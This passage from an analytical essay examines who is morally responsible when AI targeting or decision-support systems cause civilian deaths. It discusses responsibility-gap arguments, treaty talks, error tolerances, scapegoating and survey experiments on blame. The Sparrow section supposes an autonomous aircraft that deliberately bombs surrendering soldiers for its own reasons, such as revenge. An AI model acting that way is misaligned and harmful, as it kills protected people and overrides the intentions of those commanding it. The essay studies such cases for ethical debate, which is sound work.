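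By July 2026 the text also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these requirements. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A building used as a depot would not qualify, because it could later be used as a clinic.

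The expert group adopted its report by consensus in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, its chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include measures on responsibility and accountability. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the references to design and development and to all four of the July requirements, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

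Of these changes, the loss of traceability probably damages accountability most, because an inquiry cannot question the person who lowered a threshold if no record shows who did it. The expert group could put the requirement back before 2028, although Russia or the United States could take it out again.

Even a treaty based on the July version would not apply to the clinic strike, because the talks cover autonomous weapons and the depot detector was a decision-support system.

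## Whether anyone is morally to blame

A court would probably acquit everyone involved in the clinic strike of attacking civilians, because none of them meant to. Some of them may still be morally to blame. People blame a surgeon who skips a check and kills a patient, even though nobody thinks she wanted the patient to die.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. She must have had enough control over it, which roughly means that she could have done something else that would have made a difference. She must also have known what she was doing, or been in a position where she should have known. If a stranger secretly swaps the labels on two drugs, the nurse who gives the wrong one lacks the knowledge that blame requires.

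Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault. If the nurse picks up the wrong drug because she never reads labels, many philosophers trace the blame back to that habit. Applied to the clinic strike, the two conditions give roughly this result:

| Person | Control | Knowledge | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who approved the target | Could have rejected it | Had a map marking the clinic but did not open it | Some, reduced by the quota |
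| Commander | Could have slowed the cell down | Knew that one depot flag in ten was wrong | Probably the most |
| Staff who tested the model | Could have tested it on towns or warned the commander | Knew that they had used only open country | A good deal, if they kept quiet |
| Person who labelled the pictures | Could have labelled them correctly | Could hardly foresee this strike | Little |

Some philosophers think that learning machines can leave a table like this one with nobody to blame in any row.

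### Matthias and the machine that keeps learning

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that the maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that goes on learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Better engineering could not have removed every such mistake, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.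 Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

His argument is strongest for machines that learn while in use. Engineers usually fix the parameters of an image detector before an army uses it, so the army can test the same model it will field. An army could field a weapon that keeps learning, but somebody would have to choose to do so. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even a self-learning weapon may be morally acceptable under some restricted conditions, despite being unpredictable.

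Matthias also considers the reply that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. They might know, for instance, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He rejects this reply because such a prediction does not guarantee that any particular lift will work properly. That is true, but blame does not require a guarantee. The commander in the clinic case knew how many depot flags were wrong, though not which ones, and that was reason enough to have them checked.

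Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies. It gives many false alarms because its designers wanted it to miss as few cancers as possible. Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best he could and is not to blame for a false alarm. He may be right about the blame, but the example counts against him because the programmer clearly controlled the balance between false alarms and missed cancers. Whoever sets the threshold of a targeting model has the same control over its errors.

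### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this worry into the best-known moral argument against autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they want to surrender but has its own reasons for killing them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or it may want revenge for the destruction of other robots. Sparrow asks who could be put on trial for the killings.

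He begins with the programmers, who are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, an autonomous machine can learn from experience and make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

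The commanding officer is the obvious alternative. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that she is responsible if it does. He thinks this reasoning does not apply to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because her orders influence its actions but do not determine them. In his view, blaming her for the weapon's choices becomes less fair as it becomes more autonomous.

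The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but a grieving relative would not accept this as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that mattered morally. If it could, it would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk of death.

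Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He gives two main reasons for this requirement. First, an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Second, the rules of war presuppose someone to whom they apply. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidental deaths, but not that an army may use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

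Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too immature to bear full responsibility for them. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, the weapons will also make decisions outside their commanders' control without being able to bear full responsibility. It would then be unfair to blame the commanding officer, but also unfair to the dead to blame nobody.

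Sparrow's argument covers fewer cases than people often suppose. He stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error and knew whom it was bombing, and he accepts that the comparison with artillery works for existing weapons. When a model misclassifies a clinic as a depot, the error is much closer to a shell landing in the wrong place than to an act of rebellion.

Sparrow extends the worry to decision support. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on icons that a program has marked "friend" or "foe". Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the program is wrong. The pilot probably isn't if he had no way of checking, but the people who gave him the program could still be, if they knew, or should have known, how often it was wrong. In a later paper, *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger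 than critics have acknowledged.

### Setting a tolerable rate of error

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Most people would hold Kony and his lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out, because they armed the children and sent them out. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets him drive off alone is responsible if he crashes.

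They then ask how people assign blame when a bridge collapses. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, an official inspects it, and drivers are supposed to respect the weight limit. If a driver takes a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge meant for five, the collapse is his fault. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make every bridge that strong could do more good elsewhere.

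Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the "tolerance level". For a targeting system, a government would set the level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the system only in the conditions it was built for. If civilians died because any of them failed to do this, whoever failed would be to blame. The level might still permit some errors, such as one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. Nobody would be to blame for deaths from these permitted errors, though someone might owe compensation.

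Simpson and Müller accept that there can be deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. Sparrow could object that the weapon shifts danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller respond by comparing the weapon to a dam built above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger, because it might burst, but the villagers are better off if their overall risk of drowning falls. By the same reasoning, the weapon must leave the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and must reduce that risk as far as is technologically feasible.

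This test is demanding because it concerns the danger to each civilian, not the share of targets that are wrong. Suppose a military whose analysts choose targets by hand attacks 200 a month and gets 10% wrong, which is 20 mistaken attacks. With software it gets only 5% wrong but attacks 2,000 a month, which is 100 mistaken attacks. The error rate has halved, but civilians face five times as many mistaken attacks. The software fails the test unless the extra strikes shorten the war or replace something worse.

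It would also be hard to show that a system passes, because armies have not published how often people pick the wrong target without software. Simpson and Müller's best examples avoid much of this problem. They think weapons could distinguish tanks and artillery from ordinary vehicles along a border, or fight underwater, where there are few civilians to hit. A system that scores a whole city's population, as Lavender reportedly did, is a much weaker candidate, especially if officers lower its threshold after testing.

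### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines a commander as controlling an outcome if it would happen whenever she gave a certain order in similar circumstances, and would not happen if she didn't. When she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region, she controls whether there is any risk of an attack, but not whether the weapon attacks a particular lorry, because in slightly different circumstances it might have attacked another.

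Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. He is responsible because he chose to run the machine.

The killer wants somebody dead, whereas the commander may hope that the weapon attacks only lawful targets. Himmelreich therefore adds the example of a mountain rescue. A leader sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for the decision and perhaps apologise, but may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a commander can be answerable for a mistaken strike without being to blame for it.

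This answers the claim that commanders have no control, but it establishes little more. Himmelreich describes the outcome the commander controls as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", given that the weapon is deployed. That description fits a very good weapon and a very bad one equally well. Whether she is to blame depends on how large the risk was, what she knew about it and what else she could have done. Himmelreich leaves most of this open, though he thinks the knowledge condition is usually met, since armies test their weapons and everyone knows that weapons sometimes fail.

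With decision support, control at least is easier to establish. If the officer in the clinic case had rejected the target, the strike would not have happened, so she controlled this particular attack even by Himmelreich's strict definition. She would lack that control only if her approval were a formality, for instance because her commander overruled every rejection, in which case he would have it.

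### Whether there is a gap at all

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the responsibility gap rests on a confusion. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears some of the responsibility, and switching it off or making it fight might seriously wrong it. If it isn't, people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

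He compares the software to an office building full of workers following procedures. If the office made a terrible decision, people would ask who designed the procedures, and he sees no moral reason to treat software differently. He also worries that talk of a gap encourages designers and commanders to think their own conduct needs no examination.

Robillard's choice between agent and non-agent leaves out intermediate cases such as children, but this hardly matters for current targeting models, which have no ends of their own. It is harder to say whether anyone made the model's decision. Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, treats autonomous weapons as carrying out their programmers' decisions. This describes a hand-written rule well, but it fits a trained model less well, because nobody decided that men unloading oxygen cylinders at night should count as evidence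 of a depot. The programmers did decide how to train and test the model, though, and they can be to blame for doing it badly.

A better objection, from someone who commented on Robillard's article, is that there may be a responsibility gap in practice even if there isn't one in principle. When many people contribute to a system over several years, investigators may be unable to work out who did what. Careful records would close much of that gap, but an army that does not keep them could leave it open indefinitely.

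The philosopher Daniel Tigard is also sceptical that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons, judging character and imposing sanctions. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to deal with harm done by machines, and that people can even direct some of them at the machine, for example by correcting it. Correcting a model is useful, but a bereaved family probably wouldn't accept it as a substitute for blame.

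Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when such gaps occur and why they would be bad. It is difficult to say when they occur, because someone who releases a machine expecting it to kill innocent people is obviously still to blame. Königs also doubts that gaps would have terrible consequences or violate the rules of just war. He seems right that a death for which nobody is to blame need not be worse than one for which somebody is. If a weapon killed fewer civilians, it would be strange to reject it because its rare errors were nobody's fault. But blame gives people a reason to be careful, so a gap could lead to more errors.

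### Too many people to blame

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that the problem is too many responsible people, not too few. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, had already proposed looking for responsibility throughout the military chain of command instead of in a single culprit.

One person's blame for a death does not by itself reduce another's. If two men push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each is fully to blame for the death. In the clinic strike, the commander's quota may partly excuse the officer, because it left her so little time, but the testers' carelessness does not excuse the officer or the commander.

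When many people share the blame, it can still look to outsiders as if no one is to blame. The officer can point to the quota, the commander to the test, and the testers to the labels. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that states benefit from this, since they can blame the algorithm for an "error" and present civilian deaths as unintended. The article is openly polemical, but readers can see the temptation to shift blame without accepting its account of Gaza. An army could reduce that temptation by deciding before the strike who must check the training data, who may change the threshold and who can stop the work. After a mistake, anyone who had neglected one of those duties would find it harder to blame a colleague.

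People can also be to blame for refusing to use a system. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander may do wrong by choosing a familiar but less discriminating human process when AI could reasonably reduce harm to civilians. That is correct if there is good evidence that the AI would reduce this harm. A vendor's promise or a higher number of targets per day is not enough.

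### The wish to punish, and the nearest person

The legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. When something terrible happens, people want to punish someone who deserves it. If a robot did the harm, they may find no such person, and punishing the robot will not satisfy them. Danaher warned that they might then punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law, though he also saw a chance for societies to become less attached to retribution.

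People can want someone punished for a death when nobody deserves it, even if no robot was involved. The United States punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike. Any anger the families felt about this would be a reason to explain what happened and pay compensation, but not to punish an analyst who did her job properly.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls one form of scapegoating a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to a complex system, who may have had very little control over it, absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the system and the company behind it.

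A crash in 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez bore some of the blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop watching a car that usually drove well.

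An analyst with 20 seconds to approve each target would be in a similar position. Officials could truthfully say that a human had made the decision, even though she would have had almost no chance of making it well. So far, though, armies seem more inclined to excuse everyone than to blame the person closest to the error. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Pentagon withdrew even the air-defence officer's letter of censure. An operator seems more likely to become the crumple zone when a scandal forces an army to name somebody.

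### Experiments on blame

Hellström predicted in *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (2012) that people would come to hold robots responsible. Later experiments partly support him.

*AI in the Sky*, a 2019 paper by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, reports three survey studies about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would put a child's life at risk, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. In different versions, a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone decided whether to launch it. About 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51% about the drone. Of these participants, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding.

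However, the choice to launch the missile or cancel the strike had a different effect on how much they blamed the human than on how much they blamed the machine. The researchers think this is because people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which could justify his actions, and were less ready to see a machine that way.

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen later gave Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. Many were willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the people who worked with it. They also strongly wanted retribution, as Danaher had predicted.

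By contrast, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than when it alone was at fault. This finding is closer to Elish's crumple zone. The results may differ because the weapon in Sparrow's scenario acts on its own reasons, while the car only fails to brake. A strike in which an officer approves a bad recommendation is more like the shared-control car, so the public might blame the officer.

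None of these experiments shows who deserves blame. Participants read short descriptions in which nobody had set a quota or skipped a test, and the military scenarios did not involve mistaken identity. But if the results carry over to real strikes, a government could benefit from describing its software as an independent decision-maker, because people may then be more lenient towards its commanders.

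### What each defect takes away

Missing understanding, unchecked data and opacity might each deprive everyone of control or knowledge, or might only change who is to blame.

#### Missing understanding

People still have control when a model lacks understanding, because the officer can reject the target and the commander can switch the system off.

Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders lose responsibility as machines begin to act for reasons of their own. A critic therefore cannot easily argue both that a model is only an optimiser and that its independent choices excuse its commander. The less a model resembles an agent, the closer its use is to firing artillery, for which the commander is responsible.

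People also cannot usually plead ignorance of the software's lack of understanding, because anyone fielding such a system should know about this limit. A junior officer might not know if the vendor had told her that the software understands context as a person does. She would then have some excuse, and the vendor and whoever accepted its claim without testing it would be more to blame.

#### Unchecked data

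Unchecked data can leave an officer without the knowledge she needs. If her headquarters tells her that experts have validated the model, she can reasonably believe it. But somebody at headquarters either knew that this was false or failed to ask. Commanders can be aware that they don't know how good the data are, and that is a reason to limit what the model may do.

Sometimes nobody can check the data in time. An army under attack might have to choose between using a poorly tested detector and firing at everything that approaches. Using the detector could then be right, and the person who chose it might deserve no blame for its mistakes. She would have had control and known about the risk, so her defence would be that the alternatives were worse. That is much harder to argue when the target is a building and the strike can wait until the next day.

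A system could also have a fault that no reasonable check would have found. If an enemy had secretly altered a few training images, even though the army had taken proper care to prevent this, the enemy might be to blame and the army blameless.

#### Opacity

Even the engineers may be unable to say why the model gave a particular score, but people's minds are partly opaque too. Blame requires that someone could have foreseen the danger and avoided it, not that anyone can fully explain how the mistake arose. A doctor can be to blame for prescribing a drug with known side effects even if no scientist understands how it causes them.

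Opacity can make a system's users more culpable. Wood and Rebera observe that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to dangerous results. An officer who knows that a model sometimes fails in ways nobody can explain has more reason to check its output against other evidence.

The hardest case is a failure that good testing did not reveal. Suppose an army tests a model on 10,000 realistic scenes and finds no serious errors. It can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.03%. If the model later mistakes a clinic for a depot because of an odd combination of shadows, nobody could have predicted that mistake, and perhaps nobody is to blame.

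Even this excuse gets weaker as the army uses the model more. At 5,000 scenes a day, an error rate just below 0.03% would still produce one or two serious errors a day. The commander would then have to argue that she had taken every reasonable precaution and that fighting without the model would have put more civilians in danger.
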